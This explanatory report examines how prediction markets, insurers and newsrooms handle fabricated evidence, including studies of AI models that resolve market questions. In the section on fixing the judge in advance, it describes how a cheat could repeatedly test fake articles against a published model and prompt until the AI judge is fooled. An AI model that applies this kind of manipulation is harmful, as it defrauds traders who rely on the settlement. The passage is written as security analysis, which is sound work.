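If the reviewers can't find out what happened either, they have no grounds for slashing anyone. The model excludes ambiguous markets because voters can't deserve punishment for missing a correct answer that doesn't exist. In one such market, people bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. When an event is fabricated, a true answer does exist, but voters who can't discover it are in much the same position. Each voter's safest course is to guess what the reviewers will decide. A rule set in advance could avoid this by returning the stakes when the evidence is inadequate, but bettors who expect to lose would then have a reason to spread confusing fakes.

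### How an AI resolver reaches an answer

An AI model could make checking easier for the voters, or it could replace them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a thesis by Kota (2026), tested replacing them on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already settled. For each question, a program searched the web and collected up to ten sources published no later than a day after the settlement date. It then gave a language model the sources, the question and the rules. The model returned "yes" or "no", a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons.

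The three models Kota used, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each gave the right answer 81% to 82% of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 59%. Combining the models' answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%. Kota also describes an earlier test on 1,660 Polymarket questions by Chainlink Labs, whose software supplies data to blockchains.

| Type of question | Three models voting (Kota) | Chainlink's single model |
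|---|---|---|
| Sports | 92.9% | 99.7% |
| Elections | 91.3% | not given |
| Politics | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Cryptocurrency | 66.1% | 85.0% |
| Companies | 58.0% | not given |
| All questions | 83.4% | 89.3% |

Chainlink tested only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which tend to get more press coverage, and it didn't rule out that some of the answers were in its model's training data. But in both tests, the models did well when many outlets published a clear result, as they do after a football match, and badly when the answer depended on a price at a certain moment or on a company's obscure announcement.

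These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer reading mistakes. But newer models still can't use information that the search fails to find. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed a certain level by the end of 2025. The search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of later figures as a sign that the index had not exceeded that level.

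UMA's own resolver, OOTruthBot, costs about half a cent per decision. It sends some questions to a program that looks up data and others to an AI search service, and it can answer "too early" when the evidence is thin. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one passage and 78% in another. The bot also compares its answers with live prices on Polymarket. This catches blunders, but it gives traders some influence over the bot, since anyone who moves the price changes the figure it checks its answers against.

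Resolving all 1,189 of Kota's questions at half a cent each would cost about $6, but a resolver as accurate as his best one would get nearly 200 of them wrong. In deciding whether an AI resolver is worth using, the price per decision therefore matters far less than whether anyone can catch the errors before payout.

### Why three models are not three witnesses

If three models were each right 82% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Kota's majority vote was right only 83% of the time, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

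He also had the models read each other's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy was only 76%, which he attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. But by his own count, the models changed their answers in just 88 of 3,567 cases, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of seven percentage points, so most of the gap must have existed before the models read each other's reasoning. The two versions used different prompts, which may be part of the reason. The experiment gives no support for debate among AI judges, but it is only weak evidence that debate does harm.

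The three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and in those cases they were right 97.9% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota suggests settling the confident, unanimous cases automatically and leaving the rest to people. He found the cut-off for high confidence using the same data he used to measure accuracy, so the rule still needs a test on new questions.

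The rule also depends on nobody trying to deceive the models. All three read the same ten sources, so one fabricated news report in that set would push them all towards the same false answer. Their agreement would then keep the system from calling a human.

### Agreeing with a vote is not the same as being right

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested AI judges on disputed markets, where they would be most useful. They asked five models with web access to decide 259 disputed Polymarket markets and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, in 232 markets (89.6%), and a search version of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed least often, in 71.4%.

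These percentages measure agreement with UMA. A model that correctly answered "no" in the minerals-deal market, for example, would have been marked wrong. If UMA was wrong in 5% of the 259 markets, the best model's true accuracy could be between about 85% and 95%, depending on how many of UMA's errors it shared. The date limit was also only an instruction in the prompt, so a model that found a report of the result could have copied the answer.

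Kota's figures have a milder form of the same weakness, because his answer key consists of Kalshi's own decisions. Kalshi has made mistakes too, as with the football win totals in January. But its ordinary markets are less contentious than UMA's disputes, so the key is probably right more often.

To measure correctness, researchers would need a panel of people with no bets to establish the answers again from the original evidence, without seeing how the market settled. This would be most informative, and most difficult, for disputed markets. Researchers couldn't reliably pick those out beforehand from their wording. When Wen and colleagues showed models the rules of 549 disputed markets mixed with as many undisputed ones, the best model told the two apart with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

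### Fixing the judge in advance

The political economist Andrew Hall argues for AI judges in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets. He proposes that whoever creates a market should record the exact model and prompt on the blockchain before betting starts. Traders could then inspect the judge and avoid the market if they didn't like it. Nobody could bribe the model or issue a clarification halfway through. Hall would accept a model with known quirks as long as it was predictable, because traders could allow for the quirks in the price.

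He acknowledges that a cheat could plant stories in the sources the model consults, and expects this to be expensive with major outlets but feasible with small ones. Fixing the choice of model in advance would make such an attack easier to prepare. Anyone with access to the same model and prompt could test a fabricated article in private and rewrite it until the model answered "yes" before trying to get it published. This could bring the chance of the judge catching the fake close to zero before the cheat took any risk. A cheat couldn't rehearse this way with a human adjuster or a group of voters. Choosing at random among several models at settlement would make rehearsal harder, although the models' shared errors limit how much that would help.

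It seems safer to let an AI model propose the answer and allow people to challenge it. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Evidence Markets* for a different kind of market, in which traders submit evidence as well as bets. A language model checks each piece of evidence by default, and anyone who thinks it has made a mistake can stake money on a dispute. In an ordinary prediction market, the same arrangement would mean that people didn't have to check thousands of football scores and could judge only the contested cases. It would still miss a false answer that nobody challenged.

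### Companies and committees that decide

Kalshi's own staff settle its markets, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Liu and colleagues rate this kind of arrangement as safe from both honest errors and manipulation, and list labour as its only drawback. That rating is generous because it assumes the operator is honest and careful. But an exchange's licence and future fees work like a deposit. It would put them at risk if it rigged a result, and they are worth more than it could gain from most single markets. Traders also know whom to sue, whereas anonymous token holders risk only their tokens.

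Credit default swaps are an older example of settlement by vote. These contracts pay out when a company or a country defaults on its debt. It isn't always obvious whether a default has occurred, so committees of major market participants vote on the question. Like UMA's voters, members may therefore have a financial stake in the answer. According to a16z crypto, critics have accused the committees of opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistent rulings, and a 2024 review openly acknowledged the difficulties. Using established financial firms as voters has evidently not removed the conflict of interest, but it does make the voters easier to identify and hold to account than the owners of anonymous wallets.

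### Refusing to list the bet

The American rule against listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation could prevent some of these problems before trading starts. In an advisory issued on September 22, 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) applied this standard to "mention markets", a popular type of bet. *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes these as bets on whether someone will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the staff presume such contracts are open to manipulation and expect an exchange to make a stronger case than usual before listing one.

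No deposit, vote or AI judge could solve the problem the staff had in mind. Suppose a company's chief executive tells a friend to bet that she will say "blockchain" on an earnings call, and then says it. The recording is genuine and the market settles correctly, but the friend has still cheated everyone who bet the other way. The only remedies are to punish the people involved or not to offer the bet.

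A staff advisory is easier to change than a regulation, and the CFTC's recent regulations deal with other matters. A rule announced on November 23 covers data reporting for certain event contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Another, approved on December 4, sets out how the agency will decide whether bets involving terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts are contrary to the public interest. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that this rule takes effect 60 days after publication. A war contract could pass the public-interest test even if its settlement depends on a map that one employee can edit.

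In March, the CFTC asked for comments on a range of subjects, including the core principles that exchanges must follow, but its June proposal covered only the public-interest question (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). In August, KPMG's *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) listed rules on the core principles and on blockchain-based markets as possible later steps.

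## How do insurers and retailers cope with generated photographs and receipts?

An insurer has already sold the policy by the time a doubtful photograph arrives, so it can't avoid the problem as an exchange can by refusing to list a bet it can't settle safely. It must pay, question or refuse the claim, and much of the evidence comes from the person who would be paid.

### From upload to payment

When a driver uploads photographs of a dented door to a service like GEICO's, an adjuster reviews them instead of visiting the car. Software can now do some of that work. *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, from the American analytics company SAS, describes a system the company built for an insurer facing a surge of fake receipts. The system checks each image for signs of manipulation, reads any text and uses a language model to help spot suspicious content. It then produces a risk score, which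 the insurer can use to approve the item automatically, send it to a person or reject it.

Other software checks the people involved in a claim. At Zurich, a handler enters the details of a claim, and a platform picks out the names, addresses, businesses and solicitors connected with it. The handler then sees any links to other claims or warning flags, and a rating of how likely fraud is. A low rating speeds up the claim, while a high one may send it to the fraud team.

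If a claim scores well, an insurer that uses automatic approval can pay it without anyone having looked closely at the door or the photographs. It is unclear how often this happens, but Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) gives a hint. It surveyed 300 American claims managers and executives about doctored photographs and documents. Only 44% said their companies relied on manual review to catch them, and half of those required it for every submission. So a person checks everything for fakes at about one company in five, although adjusters elsewhere may still look at the photographs to price the repair.

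### Why small claims are the most exposed

SAS acknowledges that insurers build the cost of some fraud into their prices, and it describes the goal as preventing the biggest frauds without alienating trusted customers. This makes commercial sense, but it leaves small claims with the least scrutiny.

Penalties also protect less well against fraud in small claims. American insurers often pay the undisputed part of an exaggerated claim, but a British insurer may refuse all of it. *DRN-5976515*, an early 2026 decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, concerns a claim for three missing cows. The owner sent the insurer, Zurich, a valuation letter on which someone had changed £1,200 per animal to £1,280. When Zurich contacted the auctioneer who had written the letter, he confirmed the lower price, and Zurich refused the whole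 claim and ended the policy. The auctioneer later said he had altered the letter himself, but the ombudsman found that Zurich had acted fairly.

The alteration would have added £240 to a £3,600 claim. If the insurer refuses the whole claim when it detects an exaggeration, adding £240 loses the customer money on average once the insurer catches more than 6.25% of such attempts. But a driver who makes a $300 dent look like an $800 one stands to gain $500 and lose only $300, so the insurer would have to catch more than 62.5%. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Can Slash Insurance Fraud*, the consulting firm Deloitte estimates that insurers catch 20% to 40% of exaggerated claims. Any estimate of undetected fraud is rough, but on these numbers refusing the whole claim would deter the cattle owner and not the driver. The driver would need some other reason to be honest, such as the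 fear of losing his policy or getting a criminal record.

### What the fakes look like

In *The White Lie Effect*, the British insurer Admiral lists five recent examples of deceptive images. One customer used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Another changed the number plate in a picture of a damaged car to claim twice. Two used Photoshop, one to add damage to the back of a vehicle and the other to add it to designer shoes. The fifth sent in pictures of damaged luggage taken from the internet. Only the watch picture definitely involved AI, though Photoshop now includes AI tools. Admiral calls many of the images it sees amateurish, but its staff are more likely to notice bad fakes than good ones.

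Some fraudsters support an altered picture with a forged invoice. Auto Express describes a van driver who edited damage onto a photo of his front bumper and sent it to the insurer LV= with an invoice for more than £1,000 in repairs. LV='s investigators found the unedited photo on the driver's social media profile.

Often only a small part of the picture is false, as when a driver edits a photo to make a real dent look deeper. SAS made examples to show how little an image has to change, including a small crack in a coffee table and a coffee stain on a chair, either of which a landlord could use against a tenant. SAS also mentions a host on a large short-term rental service who used manipulated images to falsely accuse a guest of causing thousands of dollars' worth of damage.

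Criminals also fabricate whole sets of evidence. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, describes convincing photographs and police reports for crashes that never happened. But people forged matching documents before image generators existed. *Detected insurance frauds in 2018* (2019), by the Association of British Insurers (ABI), describes a man who claimed nearly £20,000 from several travel insurers for holidays he said he had cancelled because of illness. He supported the claims with fake airline tickets, bank statements and hotel e-mails, and went to prison for 16 months.

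A generator makes it easier to keep the names, dates and amounts consistent across a set of fake documents. However, each additional document usually names someone the insurer can contact, such as an airline or a police force. A full set may be easier to expose than a single photograph if the insurer contacts them.

### Refunds and expenses

Retailers face a similar problem when a customer says that a mug arrived broken and sends a photograph that could be generated. The retailer can check the claim by asking for the mug back, but return postage and handling may cost more than a $15 mug is worth. If it gives a refund without a return, the photograph may be its only evidence. It can still limit its losses by requiring returns for items above a certain price, or from customers who ask for refunds unusually often.

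In Verisk's survey of 1,000 American consumers, 41% said they knew someone who had used AI editing tools to alter or create a photograph, video or document for financial gain. The question gave product returns, insurance claims and online sales as examples. The answers can't be used to calculate a rate of refund fraud, because they mix different kinds of fraud and many people may know the same offender.

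Employers often reimburse staff based on a photographed receipt, and Debevoise lists a fabricated lunch receipt among its examples of fakes. If the employee paid with a company card, the employer can compare the receipt with the card company's record, which the employee can't edit. That record confirms the restaurant and the amount, but not whether the meal was for work. If the employee paid in cash, the receipt may be the only evidence. But an employee who forges a $40 receipt risks losing their job, while a dishonest shopper may only need to open a new account if caught.

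Insurers' fraud figures are easy to misread, but the scale of refund and expense fraud is even harder to establish. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) notes that insurers have the clearest numbers because claims leave written records.

### What the fraud figures count

Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, said it uncovered more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. That total covers every kind of suspected claims fraud, including a collision that fraudsters caused deliberately to claim £470,000. Aviva said that a growing number of claims came with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, but it didn't say how many.

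It was also the first total to include the brands of Direct Line, a rival Aviva bought in July 2025. Aviva's *Fraud on the rise but fraudsters facing the consequences* (2025) reported just over 6,000 fraudulent claims worth £60 million for the first half of the year. Doubling those figures gives about 12,000 claims and £120 million, so much of the apparent jump probably came from adding Direct Line.

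The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, nevertheless attributes the whole sum to people using AI tools. An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD labels it as AI-generated.

The totals below, from other insurers and the ABI, measure different things, and none is a count of AI fakes. Allianz UK's figure covers policies as well as claims (Recamara, 2026, *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*). Zurich's covers casualty, motor and property claims (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*). The ABI's figures cover the whole industry (Actuarial Post, *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*).

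| Insurer | Period | What the total covers | Cases | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British insurers together (ABI) | 2025 | Detected claims fraud | 93,900 | £1.34 billion |
| Aviva, with Direct Line | 2025 | Suspect claims | over 18,400 | £233 million |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | Suspected fraud, including policy fraud | over 34,200 | almost £174 million |
| Zurich UK | 12 months to autumn 2026 | Casualty, motor and property claims | 4,359 | £109.3 million |
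| Admiral | 2025 | Motor, home and travel claims | not given | £86.8 million |

The average case is worth about £5,100 at Allianz and £25,100 at Zurich. The gap is probably due more to differences in what the companies count than to differences in their customers' honesty.

In 2018, before image generators were in common use, ABI members detected 98,000 fraudulent claims worth £1.2 billion, slightly more claims than in 2025. Fraudulent property claims, which often depend on photographs, fell from 20,000 to 17,700 over the same period, though their value rose. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the ABI has revised its methods. But if image generators had led to many more clumsy fakes, the number of detected cases should have risen. An increase in convincing fakes wouldn't appear in these figures, because insurers would have recorded them as honest claims.

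"Detected" fraud also includes some doubtful cases. The ABI's definition, published with its 2018 figures, allowed insurers to report a suspected fraud if a handler had a specific suspicion and challenged the customer, who then stopped replying or withdrew the claim without a credible explanation. The ABI acknowledged that some of these customers might be innocent. An insurer can therefore raise its count of detected fraud just by challenging more people. Admiral's total rose by 71% in 2025, which the company attributes partly to better detection.

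The number of detected travel insurance frauds rose by 85% in 2025 to 4,500, but their value rose by only 16% to £8.6 million, so the average fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. Easily made fakes might be expected to produce this pattern, but better screening of small claims would have had the same effect. Travel also accounts for less than 1% of the value of detected fraud.

Aviva says fraudsters are moving away from staged collisions and towards exaggerated claims. Across the industry, though, the ABI found that contrived incidents and losses rose by 30% to around 5,600 cases. Exaggerated claims remained far more common, at 26,900 cases. Neither count lists claims with generated pictures separately from those with inflated repair bills.

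### Percentages from companies that sell detection

Many of the more dramatic figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Verisk, for example, sells image analysis and promotes it with a survey of claims professionals. It reports that 98% of respondents thought AI editing tools were driving a rise in fake media, and that 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents. Verisk publishes the survey's sample sizes and dates, but the 99% figure doesn't show how common fakes are, because anyone who had seen even one would be included.

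Claims Journal's *Survey* (2024) reports that 19% of British claims handlers believed one claim in four involved fake supporting documents. The survey came from Sprout.ai, which sells claims automation. It asked about documents created or altered with "AI or digital tools", which would include ordinary photo editing. It measured handlers' suspicions, which no one checked against a sample of claims.

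*AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors* (Baluch, 2026) calls AI image fraud "an exploding trend" and cites a 244% rise in digital document forgeries in 2024. That figure comes from an identity fraud report by Entrust, which sells identity checks. Baluch doesn't explain how Entrust counted the forgeries, and a rise in forged identity documents is weak evidence of a rise in faked photographs of car damage.

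SAS's *Can you spot the fake claim?* puts the average fake claim at £84,000 and says that one claim in seven is proven to be fraudulent, crediting the payments company Adyen. The ABI's average for 2025 was £14,300, about a sixth as much. Both averages could be right only if they cover very different sets of claims.

### What insurers check now

Many checks rely on *metadata*, the information a phone stores with a picture, such as when and where it was taken. Insurance News describes an Australian driver whose insurer suspected that his collision had happened before he bought his policy. His photographs were timestamped 9.38am and 9.40am, but the other driver's were timestamped 8.41am and 8.53am. The same unrelated silver car appeared in the background of both sets, which suggested that the drivers had taken them at about the same time. The claimant had sent a screenshot, and later an image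 of a computer screen showing the pictures, instead of the original files. The metadata was useful because the insurer could compare it with the other driver's photographs.

Metadata alone is weak evidence because, as Milliman notes, fraudsters can easily get around metadata checks. An insurer can instead make customers take photographs inside its own app, so they can't upload an edited file from the phone's gallery. This stops the simplest frauds, but someone can still use the app to photograph a fake on a screen.

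Insurers also look for pictures that people have used before. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6215321*, the insurer ERGO believed that a customer's photographs of water damage had already been used in several claims with her previous insurer. Verisk offers to compare new pictures with more than 600 million images from different insurers. This can catch someone who reuses a photograph or takes one from another claim, but image generators make reuse unnecessary, and a newly generated image may have no match. Sharing between companies is also patchy, and only 27% of the professionals in Verisk's survey considered it strong and effective.

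Claimants have less control over records they didn't supply. According to Baluch, claims teams increasingly consult weather records, satellite images and earlier inspections. If a homeowner blames a storm for a damaged roof, the insurer can check whether there was a storm and what the roof looked like before it. There may be no such records for a dent from a car park. Insurers can catch an absurd invoice by comparing it with typical repair prices, but a forger who looks up the usual price will pass that check.

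### What honest customers pay

These checks mean more work for people with genuine losses. Steven Craft, an insurance adviser whom Baluch interviewed, says customers should expect requests for more detail, and delays if the insurer can't verify the evidence independently. He recommends filming one's home regularly, recording serial numbers and keeping receipts and original photo files, though a fire could destroy most of these records. In Verisk's survey, 35% of the professionals expected digital media fraud to make claims take longer over the next three to five years.

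Honest people also edit pictures. About half of the consumers Verisk surveyed thought it acceptable to adjust the brightness or contrast of a claim photograph to make damage easier to see, and 41% thought it acceptable to repair a blurry one. An AI tool that sharpens a real crack may leave much the same traces as one that adds a fake crack. Among the professionals, 35% said their detection tools produced too many false positives.

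A false accusation of fraud can do harm long after the claim. The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2022 decision *DRN-3332271* concerns a couple who learned they had a fraud marker on their record when a lender refused them a mortgage. The marker came from an old claim for a stolen laptop, in which their insurer, UKI, found that the metadata of two photographs of the laptop gave a date after the reported theft. The husband explained that he had taken them months earlier for a repair, and that his phone showed the earlier date.

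The ombudsman agreed that the dates justified an investigation, but not a finding of fraud. She pointed out that metadata can be wrong if a phone's settings are wrong, and found reports of dates changing when people downloaded photographs from online storage. She concluded only that the insurer hadn't shown that the claim was fraudulent, not that the claim was honest. She told UKI to remove the marker and pay £300 in compensation.

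Lloyds had more evidence in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5284954*. Photographs of stolen jewellery appeared to date from after the burglary, and a figure given to the police had risen from £3,000 to £8,700. An investigator at the ombudsman service thought it fair to decline the claim. In the cattle case, the ombudsman wrote that an insurer alleging fraud needs "clear strong proof" and that a list of concerns and discrepancies will rarely be enough. By that standard, a detector's score probably wouldn't justify a fraud finding by itself, since detectors also flag genuine pictures. The insurer would need a second piece of evidence, which usually takes a person time to find.

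## What do fabricated events and reports cost journalism?

An insurer can withhold payment until a customer sends the original file, but an editor who finds a dramatic picture on social media often doesn't know who took it, and thousands of people may have shared it already. In a newsroom, settlement is the decision to publish. If that decision is wrong, the newsroom has to issue a correction and loses some of its readers' trust, but people who acted on the report may lose more.

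### How an editor checks a picture

If someone posts a photograph of smoke rising beside a government building, the editor starts by looking for the earliest copy. A reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online, takes about a minute and often exposes an old photograph with a new caption, but not a newly generated image.

The search tools can also make mistakes. After an attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, Google Lens described a generated image of an injured man as a "still from a BBC news report" and linked to a BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told users that the same image "appears to be a genuine photo", so checking both tools would not have exposed the fake.

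The editor then checks the location by comparing windows, fences and signs with maps and older photographs. Maps need some care too, because Wu and colleagues report that Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions from it spread. Next, the editor uses shadows to estimate the hour and weather records to check whether the street should be wet. These comparisons can prove a picture false but not true, since a careful faker can look up the weather too.

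Finally, the editor tries to reach a witness and asks the relevant authority, such as the fire department. Image generators haven't weakened these two steps, because what a witness saw on the street doesn't depend on the image file. But they are the slowest steps, and they confirm the event rather than the picture. Full Fact's *Fake image of wildlife park tiger attack circulates online* (2026) explains that after a tiger killed a man in October 2026, people widely shared an AI-generated image of the attack. An editor who had phoned the wildlife park would have learned that the attack was real, and might then have published the fake picture with more confidence.

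Checking a picture might take an hour: 5 minutes for the search, 25 for the place, time and weather, and 30 to reach a witness and an official. At $40 an hour, the check would cost $40, while Google's cheapest generator charges about 3 cents for an image, which can then be shared in seconds for free. Ten newsrooms that checked the same picture separately would spend $400 in total.

### Four minutes in May 2023

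On the morning of May 22, 2023, an image supposedly showing black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One account popular with traders shared it at 10:06, and by 10:10 the American stock market had fallen 0.26%, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. The market soon recovered. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the story to more than three million followers, and an account with a blue check mark that falsely appeared to belong to Bloomberg News also repeated it. The local fire department then announced that there had been no explosion.

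The fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had visible flaws. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) quotes the forensics researcher Hany Farid, who noticed that the grass and concrete merged, the fence was irregular and the windows didn't match photographs of the real Pentagon. But checks that take an hour can't help someone who trades within four minutes, and much of the trading was automatic. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a newsletter for investors, told Marcelo that programs turn headlines into trades within milliseconds.

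This kind of scare doesn't require a generated image. Oxley's *How AI hoaxes could move markets* describes how hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and posted a sentence about explosions at the White House. American shares briefly fell by about 1%, roughly three times as much as in 2023. The post had no picture, but traders trusted the account.

Fakes have improved since then, and some places are much harder to check than the Pentagon, which thousands of people can see from their offices or cars. One video appeared to show damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, after a Ukrainian drone attack on November 16, 2026. Lead Stories checked the video that day and concluded in *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) that it was AI-generated. Few independent reporters can visit the bridge, so an editor has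 to rely more on the video file and on officials from two countries at war.

### Stopping trains for a picture

On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture on social media appeared to show a railway bridge in Lancaster partly destroyed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains from crossing the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports delays to 32 passenger and freight services.

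The rail minister later confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Railways*, that the image was AI-generated, and said that Network Rail had treated it like any other unconfirmed report, "such as a call from a member of the public" (Hendy, 2025). A hoax phone call might therefore also have stopped the trains, though a picture can reach many people who will pass it on in good faith.

Hendy did not put a price on the disruption. As a rough comparison, Network Rail's *Lorry wedged on railway bridge for five hours causes delays to passengers* says vehicles hit railway bridges about five times a day, costing £23 million a year. That is around £12,600 per collision. The average covers everything from scraped paint to major repairs, so the Lancaster hoax may have cost much more or much less.

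Stopping the trains was still the right decision. If a false alarm costs £12,600 and running a train onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million in lives and damage, it makes sense to stop whenever the chance of real damage exceeds about one in 4,000. Software that is 99% sure a picture is fake would not justify keeping the trains running. Checking the bridge itself faster does help, and Hendy lists CCTV, train drivers' reports and structural sensors among the tools Network Rail uses. A newsroom has less at stake and can wait, since a story about a collapsed bridge is almost as useful an hour later.

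### A poll with no respondents

People can also fabricate data, which is often harder to check than a physical structure such as a bridge. In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published a fake opinion poll that put the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, nearly 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. It also published polls for the governor's races in Wisconsin and Nevada. Bass's campaign shared the Los Angeles result as a sign of momentum. The California Post and several local television and radio stations reported it, according to LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign*.

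Within days, the firm admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that it had made up the numbers, calling the polls a "short-term social experiment". The man behind the firm, a 21-year-old recent graduate named Rahil Prakash, identified himself in an interview with *The Guardian*. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) presents the polls as part of an AI-enabled flood of fabricated content, but offers no evidence that Prakash used AI. Inventing poll numbers doesn't require it. In 2010, the political blog Daily Kos said that polls it had commissioned from a firm called Research 2000 were fraudulent.

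Some organisations avoided the mistake with little effort. The document was three pages long and described its methods in a single sentence, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*. *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne, which both collect polls, asked Median for the missing details, got no answer and left its polls out. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne admitted that Median could have invented plausible replies (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*). A language model could write those replies in a minute, so e-mailed questions will probably catch fewer frauds in future. The veteran pollster Mark Baldassare recommends phoning the pollster to check that a real person is there.

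Waiting for the election would not have exposed the fraud either. Median's Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in the Democratic primary, which Crowley won by half a point, but genuine polls had also shown him far behind.

### Did the markets see through it?

Bettors had money on these races, so many people suspected a scheme to buy contracts cheaply, publish a false poll and sell at a higher price. Peoples and colleagues reported that Kalshi's price for Bass's re-election rose from about 63 to about 65 cents within 15 minutes after she shared the poll. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after her post. The typical trade in that market that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no discernible effect.

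Kalshi used the episode to argue for its product. In Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, Kalshi spokesman Jack Such calls election markets "a filter for misinformation" and says they "barely reacted at all" while campaigns and news outlets treated the poll as real. The price data shows that the move was small, as he says. Someone who had bought 10,000 contracts at 63 cents and sold them at 65 would have made $200 before fees.

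The small move is weaker evidence that traders recognised the fake. They may have ignored it because one poll rarely changes a forecast by much, or because few of them were paying attention in August. A better test would compare this move with the effect of genuine polls showing similar leads. Traders discounted Median's poll if genuine ones move the price by six cents, but not if they also move it by two. Kalshi also pointed out that a trader who put more than $1 million on another Los Angeles candidate had shifted the odds for only nine seconds, but that shows how the market responds to a large bet, not to false information.

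Prakash said he had placed no bets on these races. People with knowledge of his Kalshi account said the same, and a Polymarket employee said he didn't appear to have an account there. The Polymarket employee's statement is weaker evidence because the company's overseas exchange lets people trade anonymously.

### Writers who interviewed nobody

Editors often buy articles from freelancers they have never met. They rely on the writer's earlier work, the quality of the proposal and whether the quotations sound right. A language model can now produce a good proposal and plausible quotations for almost nothing.

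In 2025, someone using the name Margaux Blanchard placed articles in at least six publications, including *Wired* and Business Insider. Many of the people in these articles seem not to exist. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, describes how the scheme was exposed after Blanchard offered the editor Jacob Furedi a report on Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained with corpses. Furedi found no trace of the town. He asked for the public records Blanchard claimed to have requested, but she ignored the question.

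Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, had a similar experience that autumn with a writer called Victoria Goldiee. Her proposal to him quoted a Toronto doctor, who told the magazine she had never heard of Goldiee. Hune-Brown then contacted people quoted in Goldiee's published articles. Several denied speaking to her, including a Scottish law professor, who said the quotation was still "the sort of thing I might say". One design expert couldn't remember an interview, but liked the quotation and was happy to leave it in print. After Hune-Brown's enquiries, four publications, including *The Guardian*, took down her articles.

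The editor of the Scottish law journal said the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected those people to say. That used to be a reasonable check, because a forger who knew nothing of Scottish law would probably have made a lawyer say something odd. But language models are trained on a great deal of what such experts say in public, so the quotations they invent are likely to sound typical.

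Hune-Brown spent two weeks and "far too many hours" on Goldiee alone. If that meant 20 hours at $30 an hour, it cost $600, while Business Insider reportedly pays $230 for an essay. He was also repeating other people's work, since an editor who had once removed two of her articles told him he was the third person to ask about her in a couple of months. But most of his time went into tracing her past. E-mailing the ten designers quoted in one of her articles would have taken perhaps half an hour and could have stopped its publication.

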